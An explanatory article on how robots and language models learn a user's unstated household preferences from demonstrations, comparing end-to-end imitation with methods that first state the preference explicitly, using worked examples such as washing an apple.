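# Learning implicit preferences from demonstrations: end-to-end imitation and explicit preference representations

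## What it means to learn preferences from demonstrations

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a skill from records of someone else performing it. It is also called "learning from demonstration" and "apprenticeship learning". *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) treats these names as equivalent. The goal is usually to perform a task well, such as driving, walking or grasping a cup.

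Learning preferences from demonstrations means using records of a person doing a task to learn how that person likes it done, as well as how to do it. Two people can both prepare an apple well but differently. A household robot that has watched one of them should do it her way, not in some average way, even though she never told it what her way is. Researchers disagree about how a machine should use what it has watched to produce the right behaviour, and in particular about whether it should first write down the preference it has inferred.

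### What "prepare an apple" leaves open

*Learning to Plan with Personalized Preferences* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of asking a robot to prepare an apple. The request doesn't specify which apple to take, whether to wash it, how to cut it or what to put it in, and the right answers vary a good deal from person to person. A user might always wash fruit before she cuts it, for example, but her instruction doesn't mention it.

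People leave such things out partly to save effort, since spelling out every detail would take too long, and they count on the listener to fill in the rest. But Xu and colleagues also point to psychological work on unconscious or instinctive preferences, which people would struggle to put into words even with plenty of time. A robot could ask the person about each step, but that is tiresome and only works for the habits that somebody thinks to ask about.

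Writing the preference in a form that a machine can optimise is harder still. In the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) warn that a robot can exploit a badly designed objective in ways its designer never wanted, and they note that an expert sometimes finds it easier or safer to demonstrate a behaviour than to program it. But a demonstration also includes much that is irrelevant to the task, so the learner has to work out what to imitate. The user went to the sink because she likes clean fruit, but she also held the apple in her left hand and walked round a chair, and the record doesn't show which of these actions reflect her preference.

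### Demonstrations and the preferences in them

A *demonstration* is a record of a person doing a task, with no statement of why. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, writes it as a sequence of states and actions in the order they happened:

τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, s_T, a_T)

A state s is the situation at one moment (a dirty apple in the hand, with the sink two metres away), and an action a is what the person did in it. The actions might be to go to the sink, wash the apple, go to the cutting board, and cut the apple. The record can be a video, from which the machine must first work out what happened, or a text list of actions and objects, called *symbolic input*, which makes that step unnecessary.

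An *implicit preference* is a regularity in how a person wants things done that shows in her behaviour but not in her instruction. One washed apple is hardly a regularity. A washed apple on Monday and a washed pear on Tuesday, with a loaf of bread that went straight to the board in between, begin to look like a preference about fruit. (The word "implicit" has another use nearby. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis write "implicit imitation" for learning from records that show states but leave out the actions, which has nothing to do with unstated preferences.)

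An *option-level* preference concerns where or how a person does a subtask, such as putting fruit slices in a bowl rather than on a plate. A *sequence-level* preference concerns the order of subtasks, such as preparing the fruit before cleaning the counter. The classification depends on how finely someone divides the task. A preference for washing an apple before cutting it is option-level if preparing the apple counts as one subtask, and sequence-level if washing and cutting count as two.

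### Policies and reward functions

A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. Formally, it assigns a probability π(a | s) to each action a available in state s. When the user is holding a dirty apple, her own policy might assign 0.95 to going to the sink and 0.05 to going straight to the board, as she does when she is in a hurry.

A *reward function* assigns a number to how good an outcome or an action is, and a planner finds the actions with the highest total. Suppose cutting up an apple scores 5 points, each action subtracts half a point, and cutting a dirty apple subtracts 3. The plan with washing takes four actions and scores 5 − 2 = 3. The plan without washing takes two actions and scores 5 − 1 − 3 = 1, so the planner washes the apple. Without the penalty for dirt, the shorter plan would score 4, and the planner would skip the washing. The reward function encodes the preference as a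 penalty for cutting a dirty apple, and the planner goes to the sink to avoid that penalty, without any command to go there.

### End-to-end imitation, trained and prompted

*End-to-end imitation* produces actions directly from the demonstrations and the current situation, without a separate statement of the preference. Researchers use the phrase for two quite different arrangements.

One is *behavioural cloning*, which is end-to-end imitation by training. Santana describes it as ordinary supervised learning. The programmer splits the demonstrations into pairs of state and action, so the four-action apple record yields four training examples. The programmer then adjusts the model's parameters until its policy gives high probability to whatever the demonstrator did. A common measure of error for one example is −log π(a | s). If the model gives "go to the sink" a probability of 0.2 where the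 user did go to the sink, the error is about 1.61, and raising that probability to 0.9 lowers it to about 0.11. Once training ends, the programmer can delete the demonstrations, because whatever the model has learned about the user is in its weights.

The other is *in-context imitation*, which is end-to-end imitation by prompting. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026) defines it as a technique in which a trained model receives the demonstrations as part of its input and produces actions for the new situation without any permanent change to its weights. In the apple example, the prompt might contain three of the user's past sessions as text, a description of today's kitchen, and a request for a list of actions. Those three sessions are the model's only source of information about her.

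Xu and colleagues report both arrangements in one row of results under the label "end-to-end". ViViT, a model that takes video as input, was trained for 30 passes over their data. GPT-4, the OpenAI language model, was not trained on the data and only received the demonstrations in its prompt. The shared label is fair in that neither system states a preference before it acts, but a bad score means something different for a trained model than for a prompted one.

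When behavioural cloning fails, the training data may be the cause. Gammelli and colleagues describe the problem of *covariate shift*, in which the learner meets situations that the demonstrations never covered and has to extrapolate. For example, a robot that has only seen whole apples may have no useful guidance when somebody leaves half of one on the counter. The usual remedies change the data. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026), a survey that briefly covers imitation learning, mentions DAgger (dataset aggregation), in which the expert supplies the correct action for states that the learner itself has reached, and these corrections are added to the training data.

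None of that applies directly to a prompted model, because nobody fitted its weights to this user. Its failures may instead come from what it takes from its prompt. According to *Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot* (2026), which summarises earlier experiments, language models draw mostly on the format of the examples and the range of possible answers, and less on which answer went with which input. After seeing three apple sessions, such a model could reply with a correctly formatted list of short kitchen commands but leave out washing the apple. The finding about format dates from 2022, several generations of models ago, so it is only a possible explanation for failures today. The same paper cites a 2026 result in which a single demonstration brought no overall gain when a language model chose the actions itself. *SAIL* (2026) adds that performance depends strongly on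 how closely the demonstrations match the current scene, so it searches an archive of successful attempts for the ones that look most similar. Choosing better examples may therefore fix a prompted model's failures without any training.

Some systems fall under both headings. *RoboSSM* (2025) trains a robot policy on prompts containing demonstrations so that it learns to use them. At test time, it gives the policy demonstrations of an unfamiliar task without changing its weights. If such a system cuts the apple without washing it, the fault could lie in the earlier training or in the prompt, and an engineer can't tell which from the failure alone.

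### Working back from actions to reasons

*Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for behaviour that earns a lot of reward. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes behavioural cloning, which fits the policy to the data directly, from inverse reinforcement learning, which recovers a reward such that a policy acting (nearly) optimally under that reward imitates the expert. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe the contrast as one between how the expert does something and why.

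In the apple example, the user walks to the sink when she could have gone straight to the board, and the algorithm searches for reward values that make the detour worthwhile. Given the other numbers in the example, any penalty above 1 for cutting dirty fruit would work, such as 3. The resulting reward function is an *explicit preference representation*, meaning a separate object that stands for the preference and that a person can inspect. Other kinds include a label from a fixed list and a plain sentence such as "she washes fruit before cutting it". A *two-stage method* produces one of these representations in a *prediction stage* and then chooses its actions in a *planning stage*.

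### Scoring a plan against the one the user wanted

Comparing these methods requires a measure of how far a machine's plan is from the correct one. Xu and colleagues use the *edit distance* (also called the Levenshtein distance) in their Preference-based Planning benchmark, a collection of simulated household tasks. It is the smallest number of actions that must be inserted, deleted or substituted to turn the machine's list of actions into the correct list. Lower is better, and zero means the lists are identical.

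Suppose the correct plan is to go to the sink, wash, go to the board, and cut, but the machine's plan is only to go to the board and cut. Inserting the two missing washing actions at the start would correct the machine's plan, so the distance between the plans is 2.

For longer lists, the shortest repair is too hard to find by eye, so a computer fills in a grid. Each cell holds the distance between the first few produced actions (down the side) and the first few correct actions (along the top).

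| Produced so far | Nothing | Go to sink | Wash | Go to board | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Go to board | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Cut | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | **2** |

Each cell is the smallest of three sums: the cell above plus 1 (deleting a produced action), the cell to the left plus 1 (inserting a missing action), or the cell diagonally above and to the left, plus 1 if the two actions differ. The bottom-right cell is the edit distance for the whole plan.

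The measure is simple and needs no human judge, but it does not account for an action's purpose. A machine that washes and cuts correctly, then opens and closes a window for no reason, also scores 2. One that cuts first and washes the pieces afterwards scores 4, worse than one that never washes anything, although some users might well prefer late washing to none. How good a score is also depends on the length of the plan. Here an empty list would score 4, so a distance of 2 is poor. On a plan of thirty actions, a distance of 2 looks excellent, but the two missing actions may be the ones the user cared about.

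### Three views of the problem

Xu and colleagues want the machine to infer a preference from the demonstrations, state it explicitly (for example, "washes fruit before cutting"), and then plan from it.

Others would leave the preference implicit. They argue that a policy with the right training can infer what a person wants from the demonstrations and act on it without making it explicit. *RoboSSM* aims to infer the intent behind a task from demonstrations in this way.

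A more sceptical view is that we should not expect demonstrations to identify the demonstrator's preference, because many different reward functions are consistent with the same behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* calls this the core challenge of inverse reinforcement learning.

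## Why copying actions can lose the preference behind them

The argument for representing preferences explicitly starts from the concern that end-to-end imitation can miss them. In 2025 Xu and colleagues ran six models end to end on their benchmark and concluded that the models "appear to learn individual, isolated actions rather than cohesive action patterns". On this account, a model learns that people walk to objects, pick them up and put them down, but doesn't learn the habit that connects those actions, such as taking every piece of fruit to the same place.

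Their evidence is the edit distance between the models' plans and the correct ones. For option-level preferences the correct plan had 15.80 actions on average, and the distances ran from 12.23 for GPT-4, which read the demonstrations as text, to 15.94 for LLaVA-NeXT, an open model that watched them as video. For sequence-level preferences the average correct plan had 35.87 actions, and the distances ran from 27.85 to 34.76, with the same two models at the ends. A machine that answered every request with an empty list would have scored 15.80 and 35.87, so on option-level preferences LLaVA-NeXT did slightly worse than doing nothing. (Newer models do better. In the 2026 version of the paper, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has end-to-end distances of 8.72 and 24.51.)

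### What a large distance can mean

These numbers show that the plans were wrong, but not that the actions in them were isolated. For sequence-level preferences, the same numbers could have come from plans whose actions were connected.

Suppose a user prepares fruit and then cleans the counter, and each job takes 18 actions. A model does both jobs perfectly but cleans the counter first. Turning the model's list of actions into the user's requires either deleting one block of 18 actions and reinserting it at the other end, or substituting all 36. Either way the edit distance is 36, the same as for an empty list, although the model got only the order wrong. So a distance of 28 or 35 on a plan of 36 actions could come from a model that can do every subtask but hasn't learned which one this user does first.

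The option-level distances are harder to explain this way. In the simplified action lists that Xu and colleagues print, putting an object away takes four actions (move to it, pick it up, carry it somewhere, put it down), and the preferred place affects only the last two. A model that put four pieces of fruit on the table when the user wanted them on the bed would get 8 of 16 actions wrong. Distances of 12 to 16 mean the models usually got more than the destination wrong.

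The models may have struggled partly because their input was limited. The planning prompts in the paper contain the demonstrations, a list of possible actions and a description of the scene, but no separate instruction, so a model has to infer which objects to handle as well as where they go. GPT-4 could write such plans when the prompt included the correct preference, and its option-level distance then fell to 0.12. The video models also received little visual information. GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, received each video as eight stills because its interface allowed only ten images per request, and an average option-level plan has about twice that many actions. But poor perception can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-4 and Llama 3 (an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta) received the actions as text and still scored 12.23 and 14.74.

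### Fruit on the bed

Unlike the averages, an example from Xu and colleagues shows which actions each model chose. The user prefers to put fruit on the bed. In the first demonstration, she takes an orange and then an apple to the bed. In the third, set in a different house, she puts a pen on the table, a strawberry on the bed and a textbook in the bookshelf. The model is then tested in a room with a grape, a pencil and a banana.

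LLaVA-NeXT moved to the grape, then moved to the bed "with grape" without having picked it up. It then picked up the pencil and the banana, but never put anything down. GPT-4V fetched the grape, placed it on the bed and stopped. Llama 3 put the grape on the bed, then the pencil, then the banana. GPT-4, working from text, put the grape and the banana on the bed and did not move the pencil.

It isn't obvious what should happen to the pencil. Xu and colleagues say it should ideally go on the table, as the pen did, but they also count GPT-4's plan as accurate. The choice changes the scores a good deal. GPT-4 scores higher if the correct plan has eight actions and ignores the pencil, but Llama 3 scores higher if the plan has twelve actions, with the pencil going to the table between the grape and the banana.

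| Model | Objects it put on the bed | Distance if the pencil stays where it is | Distance if the pencil goes on the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | none | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-4V | grape | 4 | 8 |
| Llama 3 | grape, pencil, banana | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-4 | grape, banana | 0 | 4 |

Only LLaVA-NeXT's plan looks like a collection of isolated actions. Xu and colleagues say that the video models tended to reproduce fragments such as "move to" and "pick up", which is a fair description of this plan. GPT-4V carried out the whole pattern correctly for one object and then stopped, so we can't tell what it would have done with the pencil. Llama 3 clearly learned a cohesive pattern, and even a preference, but one that is too broad. It treats the bed as the place for everything, although the third demonstration shows a pen going elsewhere. Llama 3's overly broad plan and GPT-4V's incomplete one get the same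 score in the left-hand column of distances.

All four models also planned to take the grape to the bed. People rarely keep fruit there, so this pattern must have come from the demonstrations. The plans differ in whether they followed the pattern through and whether they limited it to the cases where it applied.

One example is weak evidence, especially as the table of answers doesn't show whether they come from the end-to-end condition. But it suggests that "isolated actions" covers several different failures, which may well have different causes.

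Most of the causes researchers have proposed concern training. Xu and colleagues tested six models end to end in 2025. Five of them worked from prompts, so these causes can directly affect only the sixth, ViViT, a very small network with four layers and no language component.

### Dilution in the training loss

Behavioural cloning adds up the error −log π(a | s), measured in *nats* when the logarithm is natural, over every action in every demonstration. Two equally common users might have 16-action plans that differ only at a single branch point, where one user puts the apple slices in a bowl and the other puts them on a plate.

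A model that ignores the difference between the users can do no better at the branch point than give each container a probability of 0.5. Its loss there is −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69 nats per plan, which is the most that learning the preference could remove. If the model gives each of the 15 shared actions a probability of 0.95, those actions add 15 × (−ln 0.95) ≈ 0.77 nats. Raising the probability of the shared actions from 0.95 to 1 would therefore reduce the training loss by more than learning the preference would.

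The shared actions are probably also easier to learn. The model can learn them from every demonstration by every user, but to predict the container it has to connect this plan to what the same person did on other days. Ignoring a rare habit adds even less to the average loss. If nine users in ten want a bowl, a model that gives the bowl a probability of 0.9 for everyone loses only 0.33 nats per plan on average by not identifying the tenth.

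But the training loss is a sum, so a model can reduce it both on the shared actions and at the branch point. Once the shared actions each reach a probability of 0.99, they add only 0.15 nats in total, and the branch point accounts for more than four fifths of the remaining loss. Dilution explains why a model learns preferences late, but it explains why a model never learns them only if training also stopped too soon or the data had too few examples of each habit.

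Dilution also doesn't predict the failure in the 2025 table. A model that has learned everything except the preference would get 15 of 16 actions right and guess the container, for an average distance of about 0.5. ViViT's was 15.49, so its errors went far beyond choosing between bowls and plates. Dilution would explain a different, less conspicuous failure, in which a robot does the job competently but doesn't follow any particular person's preferences.

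The best evidence that dilution matters comes from language models, where the same arithmetic applies to words. In *NextQuill*, Zhao, You and colleagues (2025) trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, to write product reviews as a particular customer would. Ordinary fine-tuning gives every token (a word or part of a word) in the customer's real review the same weight. The researchers object that some tokens reflect the customer more than others. For example, a reviewer's catchphrase reflects them more than the lead actor's name, which anyone reviewing the film might mention.

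Their method measures this difference for each token y_t in the real review. It compares two probabilities, one from a model that has the customer's past reviews h in its input and one from the same model without them:

effect = f(y_t | x, h, earlier tokens) − f(y_t | x, no history, earlier tokens)

Here x is the product and the request. If the history raises the token's probability by more than 0.05, the token gets a weight between 0.7 and 0.9 in the training loss. All other tokens get 0.1. In the example of the bowl and the plate, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would change the sum for the preference from 0.69 to 0.62 and the other sum from 0.77 to 0.08, so the preference would dominate. Zhao and colleagues add a second loss term, which trains the model so that the history shifts its predictions towards the words the customer actually wrote.

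They score the results with ROUGE-1, which measures how many single words the generated review shares with the real one. Higher is better.

| Training | Book reviews | Film reviews | CD reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's history in the input, all tokens equal | 0.166 | 0.157 | 0.151 |
| The same, with preference tokens weighted up | 0.196 | 0.187 | 0.181 |
| Weighting plus the second loss term | 0.232 | 0.202 | 0.198 |
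| As above, but with random tokens weighted up | 0.181 | 0.157 | 0.152 |

Weighting alone improves the score by 18 to 20 per cent. The last row is a control in which Zhao and colleagues gave the high weights to the same number of tokens chosen at random, and most or all of the improvement vanished. So the gain depends on finding the right tokens, and equal weighting does seem to leave usable information about the customer in the data. (The paper's own ablation reports a much larger gain from weighting, 160 per cent on book reviews, but it measures from a model fine-tuned with no personalization at all. Three quarters of that gain already appears when the model gets the customer's history and ordinary training.)

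The gain in ROUGE-1 shrinks in a larger model. On book reviews, the full method beat equal weighting by 40 per cent with the 3-billion-parameter model and by 6 per cent with a 7-billion-parameter one. On CD reviews, the advantage fell from 31 per cent to under 2. Zhao and colleagues say the gap widens with size, which is true in absolute points on BLEU, a measure that also counts longer runs of matching words. The ROUGE-1 figures fit the idea that dilution mainly delays learning. On that account, a larger model learns the common material sooner, which leaves more of ordinary training for the rest.

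The method is also somewhat circular. A model that makes no use of the history can't identify the tokens that depend on it, so the weighting is less useful to a model that hasn't begun to learn the preference. When Zhao and colleagues took the token weights from the original Qwen model, before any fine-tuning on reviews, the book score was 0.191. It was 0.228 with weights from a model that had already learned to use customers' histories, and 0.255 with weights from a smaller model trained with the full method.

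A token that depends on the customer's history doesn't necessarily express a preference. In one of the paper's examples, a reviewer of a wartime romance thanks the publisher and Netgalley for an advance copy and declares her review unbiased. The trained model reproduces both statements almost word for word. Matching this writing habit raises the score, but the habit is weak evidence of what she likes in a book. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that true preferences are harder to separate from incidental patterns when a user's history is short. A household robot that has watched three demonstrations faces the same difficulty.

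Dilution in this sense directly affects only models trained on the demonstrations, because prompting a model with them involves no loss calculation. It could still affect a prompted model indirectly, if the model's original training rewarded using personal details so little that it now tends to overlook them.

### Averaging over users

No weighting scheme helps if the model's input doesn't distinguish between users. Suppose an engineer pools demonstrations from many households and fits a single policy π(a | s), where the state s describes the kitchen but not the person. If 60 per cent of users put their slices in a bowl, the best-fitting probability for the bowl is 0.6, and longer training won't change that.

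A planner can turn this probability into actions in two ways. If it always takes the most probable action, everyone gets a bowl, which is the wrong container for 40 per cent of users. If it draws at random according to the probabilities, the average user gets the wrong container 48 per cent of the time, and people who prefer bowls now sometimes get plates. With several habits, random draws can also produce combinations that no user demonstrated. If half the users wash their fruit and use a bowl, and the other half skip the washing and use a plate, independent draws make half of all plans a mixture, such as unwashed fruit in a bowl.

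When the action is a number, a model trained to copy users may average their choices. If half the users cut an apple into two pieces and half cut it into eight, a model that minimises squared error will cut it into five.

The remedy is to give the model information about the user, and the baselines in the review-writing study suggest how much this can help. On book reviews, Zhao and colleagues got a ROUGE-1 score of 0.072 from fine-tuning without personalization and 0.166 from fine-tuning with each customer's history in the input. OPPU, which trains a separate small set of weights for each customer, scored 0.150. On long Reddit posts, it did better than the shared model with histories, 0.123 against 0.093. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of averaging, though. On the Reddit posts, fine-tuning without personalization scored 0.035, worse than the 0.068 of the model before fine-tuning,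 so something other than averaging must have contributed to the low scores.

In-context imitation avoids the basic form of this problem as long as the prompt contains only the relevant user's demonstrations. But a prompted model learned its general habits from text by many people, so where it neglects the demonstrations, it is likely to do what most people do, such as putting fruit in a bowl or the fridge. The models in the bedroom example did not fall back on common habits in this way.

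### Attaching the action to the wrong cue

Even a learner that knows whose demonstrations it is watching can connect the action to the wrong feature of the scene. Suppose the user washes fruit before cutting it, and the fruit comes out of the fridge in every demonstration. "Wash fruit" and "wash whatever comes out of the fridge" fit the demonstrations equally well. A robot that has learned the second rule will leave an apple from the windowsill unwashed, and may wash a block of cheese from the fridge.

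*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) identified this as a fundamental problem of imitation learning and named it "causal misidentification". It proposed a three-step repair, which the follow-up *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) summarises. The learner separates the scene into distinct factors, trains a policy that can work with any assumption about which factors cause the action, and then tries these assumptions in the environment to see which one leads to good behaviour. The number of possible assumptions doubles with each added factor, so ten factors give 1,024. The 2019 paper found the problem in natural imitation settings but tested the repair only in simpler synthetic ones.

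The 2020 paper concentrates on one misleading cue, the demonstrator's previous action, and calls the result the *copycat problem*. It arises when a policy receives a history of observations and has to predict the next action many times a second. Suppose a user carries out a plan of 16 actions in a two-minute video at eight frames a second, the rate Xu and colleagues used. The action changes at only 15 of the 959 steps from one frame to the next, so a model that always repeats the previous action is right 98.4 per cent of the time. But a robot controlled by this model would never start a new action, so if it began by standing still, it would never move.

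This is particularly bad for preferences, because they show mostly when the action changes. The user reveals that she likes clean fruit when she turns towards the sink with the apple in her hand, and the frames that follow only show her continuing to walk. A copycat can predict the walking without having learned why she turned.

Later work treats copying as a case of *shortcut learning*, in which a network does well in training by relying on an easy regularity. According to *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022), networks tend to extrapolate in this way when scenes and labels change smoothly. Letting the learner act in the environment or ask an expert what to do can resolve the problem, but the paper notes that methods limited to recorded demonstrations had received little study. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*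 (2025) still describes copying as a significant challenge and lists several remedies that make the past less available or less useful to the learner. One hides the record of past positions in half of the training examples, so the network has to find other cues. Another, Past Action Leakage Regularization, adds a penalty to discourage overfitting to information about earlier actions contained in the history.

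The copycat problem, in which a model repeats the previous action, comes from training on a particular sort of data. It can't explain the results on symbolic input, because consecutive entries in a text list such as "move to grape, pick up grape, move to bed with grape" always differ, and a model that repeated the last entry would be wrong every time. LLaVA-NeXT took its fragments of moving and picking up from the demonstrations in its prompt. They may look like copying, but the model had not learned to repeat actions by training on this user's frames.

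Prompted models can also follow the wrong cue, because three demonstrations are consistent with many. Llama 3's plan for the pencil could be an example, if the model followed the cue "an object in the room" instead of "a piece of fruit". Methods that learn an explicit reward function can have the same problem as end-to-end methods, since the learned reward can just as easily depend on the fridge.

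### Taking its own actions as evidence about the user

A language model writes a plan one piece at a time, and each piece becomes part of the input for those that follow. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) analyses what happens when such a model acts by predicting the next action from the past. If a hidden factor influenced the demonstrator's actions, the model can wrongly treat its own actions as evidence about that factor, an error the paper calls a *delusion*.

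A preference is a hidden factor of this kind. Suppose some users are washers, who wash their fruit with probability 0.95, and the rest are non-washers, who do so with probability 0.05. Given the demonstrations in its prompt, a model assigns a 90 per cent probability to its user being a washer. It has to prepare an apple and then a pear, and it samples each action from its predicted probabilities.

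The probability that the model washes the apple is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86. In the other 14 per cent of cases it skips the washing, and the input for its next step then includes an unwashed apple. In the demonstrations, a skipped wash is good evidence of a non-washer, and the model treats its own skipped wash the same way. Its odds in favour of a washer were 9 to 1. Multiplying them by 0.05/0.95 gives about 0.47 to 1, or a probability of 32 per cent. The model's one mistake thus outweighs all of the user's demonstrations and lowers the probability that it washes the pear from 86 per cent to 34, although the user has done nothing in the meantime.

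The model should treat its own action as an *intervention*, something it brought about rather than observed. An intervention carries no information about its hidden causes, so the model should stay 90 per cent confident and wash the pear with probability 0.86. It may still learn about the user from what happens afterwards, for example if she sighs and takes the apple to the sink herself.

To make this distinction, the model must identify which parts of the record it caused. *Shaking the foundations* proposes training it to do this with a factual signal for observations, which is what happened next, and a counterfactual signal for actions, which is what the expert would have done at that point, whatever the learner did. The counterfactual signal is similar to the expert's corrections in DAgger. This method requires training the model, so a user who can only write prompts can't use it.

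The problem affects both trained and prompted models if they condition on their own earlier actions. A policy that receives only the current state mostly avoids the problem, except when that state contains evidence of the policy's earlier actions, such as a sliced apple that is still dirty.

How the planner picks its actions also matters. Xu and colleagues used settings under which a language model nearly always takes its most probable next token. In the example above, such a model would wash the apple, and that action would strengthen its correct initial belief. If the first guess is wrong, however, each later action makes it look better supported. The resulting plans would probably be coherent but suit the wrong person, which is nearly the opposite of isolated actions. Llama 3's plan for the bedroom somewhat fits this pattern, since each object on the bed makes the bed look more like the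 place for the next one. A simpler explanation is that the model misread the preference from the start, which would produce the same plan.

*Shaking the foundations* adds that the delusion can't arise without a hidden factor, and that it may therefore be negligible in many practical domains. This suggests that stating a preference in the prompt could prevent the delusion without any training. If the prompt truthfully says "she washes fruit before cutting it", the preference is no longer hidden, and a model that fails to wash the apple has no reason to treat that mistake as evidence that the pear should go unwashed too.

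## The case for predicting the preference first and planning second

The idea of writing a preference down before acting on it predates the language models that now do so in sentences. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) studied how to recover a reward function from behaviour assumed to be optimal. In a line quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018), it argued that a reward function defines a task better than a policy does because it is more "succinct, robust, and transferable". *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) repeated the claim and called it a presupposition of the whole field of reinforcement learning.

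Their own test shows what "succinct" means. They simulated worlds of 128 by 128 squares, divided into 64 blocks, and a few of the blocks gave a reward. A policy for such a world needs a direction for each of 16,384 squares. The reward function needs only 64 numbers, and Abbeel and Ng set about nine in ten of those to zero. They write it as

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s)

Each feature φ describes a property of the state s (here, whether the square lies in a particular block), and each weight w is the value the demonstrator puts on that feature.

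To find the weights, the algorithm first records how often the demonstrator's path visits each block. It then looks for weights under which the demonstrator outscores every policy found so far by as much as possible, computes the best policy for those weights, and adds that policy to its list. It repeats this until no choice of weights gives the demonstrator more than a small advantage ε. Abbeel and Ng prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the result is within ε of the demonstrator's performance if the number of demonstrations m satisfies

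m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

Here γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The formula depends on the number of features k, not the number of squares, so a larger kitchen needs no more demonstrations as long as the same few features describe it. The guarantee is very conservative. For 64 features, 95 per cent confidence and a shortfall of a tenth of the maximum possible reward, it requires about 100,000 demonstrations, whereas in the experiments a few were enough to come close to the expert.

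Copying the expert took far more demonstrations than learning a reward function. Abbeel and Ng's simplest copier repeated the expert's action on any square where it had seen the expert, and moved at random elsewhere. But the reward learner also had a model of how movement worked in the world and an exact planner, so some of its advantage came from these rather than from the reward function being short. A household robot would normally have some knowledge of this kind too, and could use it to plan with a reward function.

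If the user moves to a flat where the sink is on the other side of the room, a policy of turning left with a dirty apple no longer works. A penalty for cutting dirty fruit still transfers, because a planner can use it to work out the new route to the sink. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee covers performance only in the world where the expert gave the demonstrations, and they stress that their algorithm may never recover the expert's true reward function. Many reward functions fit the same behaviour, so a planner using the wrong one could do well in the old kitchen and badly in the new one.

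### From demonstrations to a sentence, and from the sentence to a plan

Xu and colleagues make the same move with a sentence in place of a reward function. *Inferring the Unspoken*, the 2026 version of their paper, describes the method in two formulas:

Ŝ = arg max over S of P(S | C, I, E)

Â = arg max over A of P(A | I, Ŝ, E)

C is the set of three demonstrations that the benchmark supplies, I is the instruction ("prepare an apple"), and E is the current scene. S stands for any preference the user might have, and "arg max" picks the one with the highest probability given everything after the bar. The hat on Ŝ marks it as an estimate. In the second formula, A stands for any list of actions, and Â is the most probable list given the instruction, the scene and the estimated preference. The second formula doesn't include C, so the planner gets information about this user only through Ŝ.

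Suppose the demonstrations show the user washing an apple before cutting it, washing a pear before cutting it, and cutting a loaf of bread without washing it. She also puts plates in the cupboard each time. That is a perfectly good regularity, but it has no bearing on preparing an apple, which is why the first formula includes the instruction. Three candidates remain:

| Candidate preference | Probability beforehand | Probability of what she did, if true | Probability afterwards |
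|---|---|---|---|
| Washes fruit before cutting it | 0.30 | 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Washes everything before cutting it | 0.10 | 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 0.05 | 0.01 |
| No habit, washes half the time | 0.60 | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.13 | 0.22 |

Each entry in the last column is the product of the two before it, divided by the sum of the three products so that the column adds up to 1 (apart from rounding). Ŝ is therefore "washes fruit before cutting it". With that sentence as input, the most probable plan is to go to the sink, wash the apple, go to the board, and cut. A language model reads the demonstrations and writes a sentence without filling in such a table, and the formula describes which sentence it should write.

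Xu and colleagues give two reasons for predicting the preference before planning. First, much of what a demonstration contains, such as viewpoint, lighting and room layout, is unrelated to the preference. Their videos last one to five minutes at 30 frames a second, so three of them contain between 5,400 and 27,000 frames, while the preference fits in half a dozen words. Second, when a model goes from video to actions in a single step, nobody can tell whether a bad plan came from an error in inferring the preference or an error in planning. If the model first states the preference in a sentence, researchers can score the two stages separately.

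For this preference, they also report that Gemini 3.1 Pro often skipped the washing and went straight to cutting when it planned end to end. When it first had to write a statement such as "the user goes to the sink before using the knife", it was much more likely to turn on the sink. They give no counts for this example, and the statement doesn't quite match the preference, because a robot that followed it literally would go to the sink even before slicing bread.

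Committing to one preference can also lead to an action that is less likely to be right under the model's own probabilities. Suppose a model gives 40 per cent to "serves fruit in a bowl", 35 per cent to "serves fruit on a plate" and 25 per cent to "serves all food on a plate". The two-stage method plans from the most probable statement and chooses a bowl, although the two plate statements total 60 per cent. A planner that weighted every candidate by its probability would choose a plate.

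### What each kind of statement keeps

A reward function, a label and a sentence can all fill the place of Ŝ, but they lose different things.

| Form | In the apple example | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward function | Cutting dirty fruit costs 3 points | How much she cares, compared with other costs | Anything for which the designer supplied no feature |
| Label | One entry from a list of 290 preferences | Which known preference she has | Exceptions, and habits missing from the list |
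| Sentence | "She washes fruit before cutting it" | The category and the condition | Strength, exact amounts, the look of the scene |

The strength of a preference matters when the preference conflicts with another objective. If the penalty is half a point for each action and 3 points for cutting dirty fruit, washing is worth up to six extra actions. A planner with this reward function will cut the apple without washing it if the only working sink is two floors down. The preference sentence doesn't specify this trade-off, so a planner that follows it literally will go downstairs to wash the apple.

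However, a reward function is hard to write. Abbeel and Ng note that the goal of driving may be easy to state in English (they suggest "personal happiness") but harder to express as a function of the car's situation. A sentence also doesn't need features fixed in advance, so it can include the exception for bananas. A label is the easiest to score, but choosing one of 290 conveys at most about 8 bits.

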